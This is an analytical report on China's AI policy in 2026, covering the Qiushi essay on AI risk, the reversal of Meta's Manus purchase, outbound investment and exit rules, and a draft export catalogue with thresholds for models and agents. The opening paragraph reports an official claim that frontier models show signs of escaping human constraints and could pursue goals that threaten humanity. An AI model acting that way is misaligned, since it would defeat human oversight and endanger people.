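On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much starker warning than anything in the NDRC's statement. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the passage on the journal's website eleven days later. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

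Such texts may reflect real worry among Chinese leaders and their advisers, and Framework 2.0 is good evidence for this reading. Sheehan and Singer think it was written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, because the CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later. The framework also describes dangers in open-weight models, which the government had reason to leave out, since it otherwise supports these models and they have made Chinese companies famous. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, in a commentary on the CAC's own website, named the long-term survival of humanity among the things the framework should protect.

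The other reading is that "safety" gives the state one more reason to control the industry. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* shows that the amendment that brought AI into the law also added an article placing cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership and its "holistic" view of national security. Sheehan and Singer themselves say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. The CAC's April 2026 enforcement campaign also fits this reading. According to Legal 500, it targeted missing filings, poor content review, problems with training data, unlabelled AI content and false information. In Conventus Law, the lawyer Kenneth Zhou describes Framework 2.0 as part of a wider effort to keep AI technology, data and talent with strong Chinese connections within the state's reach.

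A desire for political control explains the binding rules better than concern about safety does. It is a less convincing explanation for Framework 2.0 and the *Qiushi* essay, because they give officials no new powers and the Party can regulate chatbots without invoking human extinction. The two motives can also coincide, since, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI that escaped human control would also have escaped the Party's control.

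But China's sincere worry about AI has not yet led it to give up much for safety. The *Qiushi* essay calls for red lines and for AI to remain under human control, but not for slower development. It recommends that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It also attacks unnamed countries for their export controls, and it appeared three days before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, so it was probably meant partly for foreign readers. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice. The rules of 2026 have done little to change that balance. Developers must still make a filing before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, but they apparently need no cyber test before releasing a model's weights worldwide.

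## The Manus case and the limits on companies, staff and capital leaving China

A Chinese developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, but its owners may be unable to sell the company to an American buyer. On 27 April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore the year before. This was the first prohibition that China's screening body for foreign investment had publicly disclosed, according to the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). By mid-September the government had also put into force new rules on Chinese investment abroad and on who may leave the country.

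### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus launched in March 2025 with an AI agent that can code an app, research a market or prepare a budget. The company has no model of its own. Its agent runs on existing Western models, as Crellin (2026) explains in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Manus could offer a buyer the software around those models, the team that wrote it and a fast-growing business.

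In early 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a funding round that valued Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, at nearly $500 million. About four months after the launch, Butterfly Effect moved its headquarters from China to Singapore and cut its staff from about 120 to about 40 technical employees, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026). Crellin writes that the move got around American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on moving intellectual property and capital abroad. The American restrictions therefore helped push the company out of China, which later wanted it back.

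By December Manus had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). That month Meta announced it was buying the company for more than $2 billion. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta promised that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus" and that Manus would stop operating in China.

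On 8 January 2026 MOFCOM announced that it was assessing the deal (Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* (2026) gives the dates). In March the authorities reportedly barred Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving China. Both had been based in Singapore.

On 27 April, the NDRC prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to cancel it, as CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026) reported. The one-line decision did not name Meta or give reasons. By then Manus's website described the company as "now part of Meta", so the NDRC was reversing a sale that had apparently closed. Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", but it cut ties with Manus in June. On 11 August, Manus announced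 that it would operate independently again and delete some users' data.

### The foreign investment security review

The NDRC acted under measures that took effect on 18 January 2021. An office inside the NDRC, which the NDRC and MOFCOM lead together, runs the reviews. According to the translation in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*, a database of the United Nations trade body, a foreign investor or its Chinese partner has to file before making either of two kinds of investment:

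- any investment in the arms industry, its suppliers or other fields related to national defence, or near military sites;
- an investment that gives the foreigner "actual control" of a company in another sector important to national security, such as energy, finance, transport, "key technologies" or "important information technology and Internet products and services".

An AI company could fall under either of the last two headings. A foreign investor has control if it holds a majority of the shares, or if a smaller stake carries enough votes to significantly affect decisions of the board or the shareholders. It also has control if anything else lets it significantly affect the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology. For example, an American company that bought 20% of a Chinese maker of AI agents and also got the right to choose its head of research would probably have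 to file, because that right affects both staff and technology.

English translations differ on whether the threshold includes a stake of exactly 50%. UNCTAD's uses "more than 50%", while Baker McKenzie's *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020) uses "not less than 50%". The difference rarely matters, because an investor with half the shares would almost always have a significant impact on the company.

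| Stage | Time limit | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Initial check | 15 working days from a complete filing | No review needed, or a general review |
| General review | 30 working days | Clearance, or a special review |
| Special review | 60 working days, longer in special circumstances | Clearance, clearance with conditions, or prohibition |

The three stages add up to 105 working days, or 21 weeks if there are no public holidays. The wait can be longer, because time the parties spend gathering extra documents isn't counted, and the count starts over if they change their plan. They are not allowed to go ahead with the investment in the meantime.

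If the office prohibits an investment that has already taken place, it sets a deadline for disposing of the shares or assets. The parties must also take any other steps needed to restore the earlier situation and remove the effect on national security. If parties fail to file, the office first orders them to do so, and it can make them undo the deal if they refuse. They also get a negative entry in the national credit system, but the measures set no fines.

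### How the review reached a Singapore company

The measures cover investment "directly or indirectly" within China, including the purchase of a domestic company's shares or assets. Meta had bought a company in Singapore, so to apply the measures, officials presumably treated the sale as an indirect purchase of a Chinese business.

The Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou (2026) explains this in *The Meta-Manus deal* by saying that Chinese regulators put substance over form. They look at where a company developed its technology, whether its key people still have close ties to China, and how much of its data, research and business remains there. A new parent company abroad does not change these facts. Zhou compares the system with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of American businesses and also looks past the formal structure of a deal.

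This may well be how the officials reasoned, but it is a strained reading of the text. Crellin writes that Manus shut its Chinese offices in July 2025, while China Money Network writes that it closed most of its operations in China. If something substantial remained, Meta was indirectly buying a Chinese business in the ordinary sense, but if nothing did, the review covered Manus mainly because of its past. The measures do not specify how long a company remains subject to them after leaving China.

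It is also unclear why the government used this law. In January MOFCOM said it would check the deal against the rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). The security review may have been easier to use. Under export rules, officials would have had to show that Manus had transferred a controlled technology without permission. Under the security review, they only had to find that the purchase affected national security, and the measures expressly allow them to reverse a completed deal.

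Zhou infers four motives, none of them official:

- **Technology.** Manus had developed its algorithms and its methods for coordinating several models largely in China, and some of them may have needed an export licence.
- **Data.** Meta might have gained access to sensitive data connected to China.
- **Evasion.** The move to Singapore looked like an attempt to escape Chinese regulation.
- **Rivalry.** The deal would have strengthened a leading American technology company at China's expense.

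The evasion motive fits the sequence of events best, since Manus moved, cut its Chinese staff and sold itself to Meta within about six months. The Chinese magazine 南风窗 describes this as building the technology in China, setting up a shell company in Singapore and selling the package to an American giant. It quotes a Fudan University research institute calling this "bathing-style" expansion abroad, meaning that the company washes off its Chinese origin. The technology motive is harder to assess. Manus's software was valuable, but it depended on Western models, so the sale would not have given Meta a Chinese frontier model.

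### What the unwinding achieved

Manus says Meta bought it on 29 December 2025. Meta had therefore owned the company for almost four months when the NDRC issued its order, and did not cut ties until June.

The business had grown quickly by the time it returned to Chinese ownership. In June The Information reported that Manus's annual revenue was running at about $500 million, up from $100 million at the time of the sale. On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital, Tencent and others, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). In July Tencent had been negotiating to become the largest shareholder, according to Dina's *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (2026). The company did not disclose its valuation but had reportedly sought $4 billion, about twice what Meta had agreed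 to pay.

Manus has only partly become a Chinese company again. It plans to hire both in China and abroad, according to China Money Network. The Information reported that it was considering a joint venture incorporated in China to prepare for a Hong Kong stock market listing. A source told Reuters that the listing process would not begin before 2027.

Manus said it would delete data that "certain users" had generated since 29 December, partly to meet "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Manus deleted the data on 23 and 24 August. Users could back up their data beforehand and restore it on 25 August, so the aim was apparently to separate the data from Meta rather than destroy it.

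The deal was meant to bring Manus's technology and core technical staff into Meta, and Meta's engineers kept whatever they had already learned from them despite the order. But such knowledge loses value quickly. While Meta owned Manus, attention moved to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone could download and study. OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, and in March Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents built on the same technology. Meta could therefore get ideas for agents elsewhere, but it lost an experienced team and a business with rapidly growing revenue.

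The clearest effect was on later deals. Manus's owners had to give up a completed sale, so other buyers now know that closing a deal does not protect it. Zhou advises founders and investors that they can no longer count on selling a sensitive technology company to a foreign buyer, even after moving it abroad. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told Chan and colleagues that the ban could deter American technology giants from similar purchases.

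### Laws, reported practice and proposals

Several limits on AI companies, their staff and their funding now exist alongside the security review, but these limits vary in legal force.

| Limit | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Security review of foreign purchases | Law | In force 18 January 2021 |
| Regulation on outbound investment | Law | In force 1 July 2026 |
| Exit bans for violating technology export rules | Law | In force 15 September 2026 |
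| Exit bar on two Manus executives | Reported practice | March 2026 |
| Travel permission for leading AI staff and their families | Reported practice | Reports from May and September 2026 |
| Pressure to list mainland companies, not offshore parents | Regulatory practice, as lawyers describe it | 2026 |
| Detailed rules on individuals' investments abroad | Still to come when the regulation appeared | No date |
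| Licences for giving foreigners control of restricted AI technology | Proposal, in the draft export catalogue | October 2026 |

### The regulation on outbound investment

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved its regulation on outbound investment on 17 April 2026, ten days before the Manus decision, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026). According to the official explanation, drafting had taken more than a year, so work must have started before Manus moved to Singapore. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* notes that neither the text nor the official explanation mentions the case. The case may have added momentum, as some observers believe, but it cannot have been the original reason for the regulation.

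The regulation covers companies, other organisations and individual residents in China who acquire ownership, control or similar rights abroad. They can do so with money, but also by contributing assets or shares. If founders now tried to repeat what Manus did, the regulation could apply at three points:

1. They put their shares or code into a new parent company in Singapore. This would probably be an outbound investment and could require a filing or approval.
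2. They send their engineers to Singapore. Article 13 treats posting technical staff abroad, training people there or giving technical guidance across the border as possible ways of transferring technology. The founders need permission if the technology is restricted, and may not transfer it at all if it is prohibited.
3. They sell the Singapore company to an American buyer. Article 15 lets the NDRC and MOFCOM review not only investments abroad but also the "transfer or disposal" of the resulting assets, if national security may be affected.

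The last of these gives officials a more natural basis for stopping such a sale than the one they used against Meta, because they would no longer need to argue that a company in Singapore was really a domestic one. The first two would let them act before the company has a foreign address and a foreign buyer.

The fines for prohibited investments are small. An investor that makes one must stop, dispose of the shares or assets and give up any illegal gains. It faces a fine only if it disobeys, and the fine is 0.5% to 1% of the investment, according to Xinhua's *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment*. That is at most $1 million on a $100 million investment. Losing the shares and the profits would cost the investor far more, and the authorities can also ban it from investing abroad for one to three years.

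The rules do not specify which types of deal or asset transfer officials would ban on security grounds, The Jerusalem Post notes, so companies cannot easily tell in advance which deals are safe. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics reads the rules as aimed mainly at Chinese companies and investors, to stop sensitive technology from leaving without Beijing's oversight, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). They would affect foreign firms through joint ventures, licensing and shared research. James Zimmerman, chair of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, thought it too early to expect foreign firms to rethink their Chinese partnerships.

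### Travel limits on AI staff

China has long restricted private foreign travel by senior officials and by executives of state companies with access to confidential information. It now reportedly treats leading staff of private AI companies similarly. ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) cites reports from May that Beijing had kept senior AI engineers from travelling because it feared that Western companies would poach them.

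By late September the travel limits reportedly extended to families. *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), an article in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, reports that founders of promising start-ups, managers and leading researchers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba need permission from the central authorities even for short private trips abroad, as do their spouses and children.

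The State Council's new regulation on exit and entry, in force since 15 September, is narrower. Under Article 4, MOFCOM and other ministries may bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has violated rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives no maximum length for such a ban, whereas bans for crimes committed abroad against national security last between six months and three years. The authorities must normally explain the ban in writing and tell the person how to challenge it, but they may skip this if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

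The article therefore does not cover an engineer who has broken no export rule. If DeepSeek's researchers do need permission for a family holiday, the authorities must be relying on some other power or on informal pressure through employers. BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) reported that a Taiwanese official, Shen Yu-chung, said the regulation would "legalize" border practices that previously had no legal basis. Taiwan's government is not neutral, and his description fits the exit bar on Manus's executives, whose deal was under investigation, better than a general permission system.

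Before the regulation took effect, the CAC tried to calm fears by saying that the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). As of 6 November, Timewell (2026), a Japanese company that publishes advice for businesses, had found no implementing rules for the technology ban and no reports of its use. The ban could still influence behaviour, because an engineer who is unsure whether a conference talk would reveal a restricted technique has a good reason not to give the talk.

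### Foreign money

Foreigners can still invest in Chinese AI companies. Outside the defence field, the security review requires a filing only when the investor gains control, so a fund that buys a small stake without special rights can usually avoid it. American investors also face a US rule, in effect since January 2025, that restricts investment in certain Chinese AI systems.

China's securities regulator is also making it harder for foreign investors to cash out through offshore parent companies, their preferred route. Many Chinese start-ups have used a "red chip" structure, in which an offshore parent owns the Chinese business and sells its own shares in Hong Kong. The regulator is now pushing companies to list the mainland company itself, as "H shares", according to the law firm Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). An offshore parent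 is convenient for a foreign fund because it can be sold whole outside China, as Butterfly Effect was. If the top company is on the mainland, a foreign buyer has to acquire a domestic enterprise directly, and the security review plainly applies. The Chinese joint venture that Manus reportedly considered would be a step toward that mainland structure.

南风窗 reports that the controls in the draft export catalogue of October 2026 would also cover foreign ownership or licensing of restricted technology, and changes in corporate control that involve foreign parties. An ordinary minority investment would still be possible, but the investor could be less sure of finding a foreign buyer for the company later.

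### Do the limits keep talent and technology in China?

The argument for the limits starts from the concentration of AI skills in a few people. Manus reportedly kept only about 40 technical employees when it left China, yet Meta was willing to pay more than $2 billion for the company. If a few dozen people can be worth that much, a government that loses them to a rival cannot quickly replace them by training graduates. Export licences for technology would also be easy to avoid if the engineers who understood it could move abroad. The consultancy Trivium, quoted by ABC News, took the exit rules as a sign of how serious China is about preventing the transfer of "key tech and technical knowledge".

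Manus is some evidence that a company can do well after losing an American buyer. Within six months of the prohibition, it had raised new capital equal to a quarter of Meta's purchase price. Larger developers also seem to have little trouble raising money. 南风窗 reports that DeepSeek's latest round had grown to 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) and that Moonshot planned to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. But these are among China's most sought-after AI companies, and an unknown start-up would find it harder to replace a foreign investor.

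The opposing argument is that founders will leave earlier. According to Zhou, regulators still consider a company Chinese if it developed its technology in China, with people who have close ties to the country and with Chinese data. A founder who wants the option of selling to Meta can avoid meeting most of these criteria by moving abroad before writing any code. The travel limits reportedly apply to leading researchers and founders of promising companies, so they also give talented graduates a reason to leave before becoming prominent and researchers already in California a reason not to return.

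This loss is hard to measure. Officials can count the companies they stopped from leaving, but not those that founders started in Singapore instead of China. The most direct test would be to compare how many Chinese AI researchers left, returned or stayed abroad before and after 2026. Even good figures would show little after only a few months under the new rules, because people decide on degrees and careers over several years.

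So far, foreign investment has changed more clearly in form than in amount. Yicai Global's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups* (2026) describes a shift from offshore dollar funds to partnerships between multinational investors and funds backed by Chinese local governments. Zhou Min, the founder of CM Venture Capital, told Yicai that both domestic and foreign investors were increasingly interested in Chinese technology. Zhou invests in that market and so has reason to be optimistic, and the comment was about interest rather than money invested. Still, the account does not suggest that foreign investors pulled out after the Manus decision.

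The limits could also affect countries outside the rivalry between China and the United States. Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, warned that the outbound rules could make it harder for Europe to access Chinese AI expertise, and urged it to find other partners, according to China Money Network. A European company can download a Chinese model without help from Beijing, but it may find it much harder to hire the engineers who built the model or bring them over to train its staff.

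The restrictions will probably work better on existing companies than on new ones. Alibaba and DeepSeek have their staff, computers and customers in China and could not leave as Manus did, even if their owners wanted to. A founder with only a laptop and access to a Western model can still leave, and now has more reason to do so before the Chinese government notices the company.

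## The draft export catalogue of October 2026

Chinese companies must check technology against the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export before exporting it. They can export unlisted technology freely and only have to file the contract with MOFCOM. Restricted technology needs an export licence first, as Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide* explains, and prohibited technology cannot be exported. On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and MOST proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue, including some of the country's most capable models. From the same day, companies had to register exports of these technologies.

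### TikTok and the revision of 2020

MOFCOM had used the catalogue on an AI product before. In August 2020 President Donald Trump signed an executive order against TikTok, ByteDance's video app, and pressed the company to sell its American business. Three weeks later, on 28 August, MOFCOM added several AI technologies to the restricted list, including technology for personalised recommendations based on data analysis, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*.

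TikTok uses such technology to choose each user's next video, so any buyer would have wanted it. ByteDance now needed a Chinese licence to transfer it. Officials had gained a say over the sale by adding a line to an existing list, without needing a new law.

Officials have also cut the catalogue back. In December 2022 they proposed narrowing another 2020 addition, on AI interfaces, to cover only interfaces in Chinese and minority languages. The final revision a year later reduced the catalogue from 164 technologies to 134, according to Covington's *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export* (2023).

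### The talks of mid-2026

In June and early July 2026, MOFCOM led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters, whose article The Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Two of them said the limits discussed covered both closed and more open models, but might apply only to future ones. One said officials had also discussed treating any leak or theft of private AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

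The American government had just cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two of the sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. Chinese officials were also investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export rules.

Reuters could not find out how the new limits would work, but pointed to a roundtable of Chinese legal experts in May. A journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised their proposal, which would sort open-source AI into tiers. Developers of basic tools would make a simple filing, and more advanced technology would face a security review. The most sensitive frontier models could not be published, or could be used only within China.

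On 21 July the Financial Times reported that MOFCOM was also consulting chip companies, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). Li's *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (2026) reports that by then the government was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. The October draft has entries that affect all three.

### A draft list and a duty already in force

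MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), Announcement No. 48, combines a proposal with a binding rule.

| | Draft list | Interim registration |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal | In force since 16 October 2026 |
| Technologies | 40: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power, 5 in biomedicine | The same 40 |
| Effect on exporters | Would prohibit 14 and require licences for 26 | They must register before exporting |
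| Timing | Comments closed on 15 November 2026 | Lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect |

An exporter has to register on MOFCOM's online system in four situations:

- it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- it licenses Chinese technology for use abroad;
- the owner of the technology, or whoever actually controls it, becomes a foreign party;
- MOFCOM requires registration in some other case, by notice or similar means.

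The exporter names the two parties and the destination, describes the technology and its intended use, and estimates the value of the deal. Exports that had begun before 16 October but were not yet complete must also be registered. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stressed this immediate effect in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). In the same article, the trade lawyer Ting Peng pointed out that registration covers more than traditional technology transfers and could affect cross-border investments and corporate deals. A sale like that of Manus would need registration if the company's technology met one of the thresholds.

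On paper, registration is only a notification. The announcement sets no waiting period and gives no grounds for refusal. It does not exclude the 14 technologies that the draft would prohibit, so a company could apparently still register and export one of them, although registering would alert the ministry to a deal it wants to ban.

MOFCOM had apparently not issued a final list by 5 December 2026, three weeks after the comment period ended. That is not unusual, since the draft of December 2022 took a year to become final. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes a smaller revision that took about six months, from January to July 2025. If the new list takes between six months and a year, it would arrive between April and October 2027.

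### Which large models the draft would restrict

The magazine 南风窗 reports that the core technology of a large model becomes restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 FLOPs (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

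The draft would also control exports based on a model's training data. China's Data Security Law protects "important data" and the more sensitive "core data", which concerns matters such as national security and the foundations of the economy. The draft would prohibit the export of large models trained on core data and restrict the export of those trained on important data, whatever their size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). A fairly small model trained on confidential records from China's power grid could therefore be barred from export, while a much larger one trained on public web pages would need only a licence.

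The compute threshold is high. A common estimate of training compute is:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. In many large models, they are a small share of the total. The factor of 6 is the sum of about two operations per active parameter to process a token and about four to calculate how to adjust that parameter.

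Suppose a model has 50 billion active parameters and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOPs

That is 9% of the threshold. To reach 10^26 FLOPs, the model would need about 556 billion active parameters with the same data, or about 333 trillion tokens with the same active parameters.

The formula covers only the main training run. If the developer then used the same amount of compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, the total would be 18% of the threshold. Officials might also count failed runs and experiments, but these would have to raise the total more than fivefold for a model of this size to reach the threshold.

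The size threshold is easier to cross because it apparently counts all parameters, not just the active ones. If the model in the example has 2.5 trillion total parameters, the draft would restrict it even though its training used less than a tenth of the compute threshold. A model that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters for every token would exceed both thresholds, since training it on the same data takes 3.6 × 10^26 FLOPs.

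The ranking condition, by contrast, depends on other developers' models. An unchanged model could become restricted because someone published a new comparison, and could later become free to export once ten better models existed. This fits MOFCOM's promise to drop outdated technology from the catalogue, but it makes planning difficult for a company negotiating a contract over several months.

### Sorting four Chinese models

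南风窗 applied the thresholds to four well-known models. Its account gives sizes, one ranking and whether the weights are public, but no training compute.

| Model and developer | 10^26 FLOPs? | 2 trillion parameters? | Global top ten? | Weights public? | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | No figure | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Over the size limit, but the public version is exempt |
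| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | No figure | Yes | Not stated | Yes, in an open version | Over the size limit, but the open version is exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | No figure | Yes | Not stated | No | Restricted |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | No figure | No, 1.6 trillion | Yes | Yes | Over the ranking limit, but the public version is exempt |

All four models are already restricted by their size or rank, so the missing compute figures do not change the result. But only Baidu has kept its weights private. It could still serve foreign customers over the internet, but would need a licence to install ERNIE 5.0 in a foreign bank's data centre.

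The exemption is clearest for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because DeepSeek put the complete weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. It is less clear whether weights count as public if anyone can download them but the licence limits commercial use.

### Agents

The draft would also restrict technology for AI agents. An agent technology qualifies if it meets all the figures in any one row of this table:

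| Ability | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy, and completes at least 90% of them |
| Teamwork | Runs at least 60 agents at once, in at most twice the time one agent needs, with at least 85% consistency |
| Use of tools | Works with at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when combining three or more |

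Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all make agents for office work that could meet these thresholds, according to 南风窗. An agent's success rate depends on the tasks it is tested on. The same agent might complete 95% of simple office tasks and 40% of difficult programming tasks. The magazine's account does not mention a standard test, so a developer could perhaps choose one that keeps its agent below the thresholds.

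Another entry covers agents that make fast decisions in complex, changing situations. It applies to agents that can plan at least 20 steps ahead or coordinate at least 10 agents, control at least 10 units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and beat 90% of humans in standard strategy games. The magazine thinks the entry is aimed at military technology, but it could also cover the decision engines behind game-playing AI from Tencent and NetEase, though the games themselves would remain free to export.

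The draft would prohibit exports of high-performance agents built specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

### Chips, clusters and cyber tools

According to Global Times, the chip entries would restrict exports of designs for 3D flash memory and for 2.5D and 3D AI chips, which combine several chips side by side on a shared base or in a stack. The conditions include manufacturing at 14 nanometres or below and advanced packaging. 南风窗 considers this a fairly low bar, which would prevent companies such as Cambricon and Huawei's HiSilicon from freely selling their designs abroad. They could still sell finished chips abroad and send designs to foreign factories for production. Sending designs for production would require an automatic licence, which MOFCOM says it will grant almost as soon as a company reports the export.

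The draft covers technology for computing clusters with at least 10,000 accelerators. This includes the fast links between chips, methods for continuing a training run after a chip fails, software that schedules communication, and ways of combining different types of chip. A Chinese company would need a licence to sell a complete cluster of this size to a customer in the Middle East, or to hand over the source code of the management software. If it instead built and ran the data centre abroad itself, it could get an automatic licence.

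The draft also covers offensive cyber technology. It would prohibit exports of AI that generates and alters malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua. Defenders also need to find vulnerabilities to fix them, which may explain why exports of the second technology would require a licence rather than be banned. Other additions cover information processing and identifying people by their voices.

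MOFCOM justifies the AI controls mainly by the danger of misuse, saying they will help keep AI under human control and protect critical infrastructure from attack. That reason fits the cyber entries, but it hardly explains why a method for linking 10,000 chips should need a licence. Cui Fan, a trade scholar, explained such entries more convincingly, telling Global Times that the catalogue can stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies.

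### Using a service and moving a technology

MOFCOM's spokesperson said in answers published by 凤凰网 that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table below shows how this test applies to a company with a restricted model.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model through an API, website, app or online software service | Not an export of the model |
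| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not an export of the model |
| Installs the model on its own cloud computers abroad | Export, but an automatic licence may apply |
| Installs the model in a foreign customer's data centre | Export that needs a licence |
| Publishes the model's weights for the first time | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Leaves weights online that it has already published | Outside the controls |

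Suppose a hospital chain in Indonesia wants to use a restricted Alibaba model. If the hospitals send their questions to Alibaba's computers in China, the weights stay there and Alibaba exports no technology. If Alibaba copies the model to its own data centre in Singapore to give faster answers, the weights leave China and Alibaba needs a licence, but it could get an automatic one because it still controls the computers. If the hospitals run the model on their own computers to protect patients' records, Alibaba loses that control, and officials can examine the deal.

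The draft therefore does not restrict ordinary online sales and mainly affects customers who want a private copy of an unpublished model. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's models were already available abroad before these rules. For a company like DeepSeek, the more important effect may be on contracts with governments, banks and other customers who cannot send their data to China.

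### "Already public" and "about to be published"

According to the spokesperson, the controls do not apply to technology that has already entered the public domain through an open-source release or an academic paper. A company that publishes restricted technology for the first time is exporting it and needs an automatic licence, although the spokesperson promised that companies could "basically" export as soon as they report.

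The legal status of a model's weights can therefore change in a day. Suppose a developer finishes a model with 2.5 trillion parameters and stores the weights on its own computers in Shanghai. On Monday the weights are restricted technology, and the developer has to apply for the automatic licence to put them on Hugging Face, where anyone abroad can download them. Once the developer publishes them on Tuesday, they are public, so a German cloud company can install them and a Chinese company can help it do so, without either asking MOFCOM.

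Only the published technology becomes exempt. The developer's training code, data and any improved version it has kept private remain subject to the rules. Publishing the weights without a licence would presumably break the export rules, but officials could not get the weights back. A government that wants to influence an open release therefore has to act before it happens, and MOFCOM learns the timing through the automatic licence.

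Under the exemption, a company needs an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one foreign customer, but only an automatic licence to publish the model's weights for anyone to use. If officials were slow to approve a contract with a foreign bank, the company could publish the weights and then install the model without waiting for the ordinary licence. Few companies would do this with their most profitable model, but those that already publish most of their work would lose little. The rules may therefore favour them over companies such as Baidu that keep their best models closed.

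This route would presumably be unavailable to a model trained on core data, because licences are for restricted technology and the draft would prohibit the export of such models outright.

### The first registrations

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV named DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading Chinese developer, as the first two companies to complete the interim registration. The account, Yuyuan Tantian, wrote that they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", as *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* reported. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

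The reports do not name any models. The controls did not cover weights the companies had already published, so the registrations presumably concerned models they planned to release or technology they wanted to license privately. If both companies applied after the announcement, they did so within six days.

The word "obtained" suggests that registration is more than a notification, since a company that has merely informed the ministry of its plans has not obtained any rights. The account may have used the word loosely, or officials may already be approving open releases under a rule that mentions only registration. Chinese developers know this kind of arrangement from public chatbots, whose "filing" with the CAC is in practice a licence.

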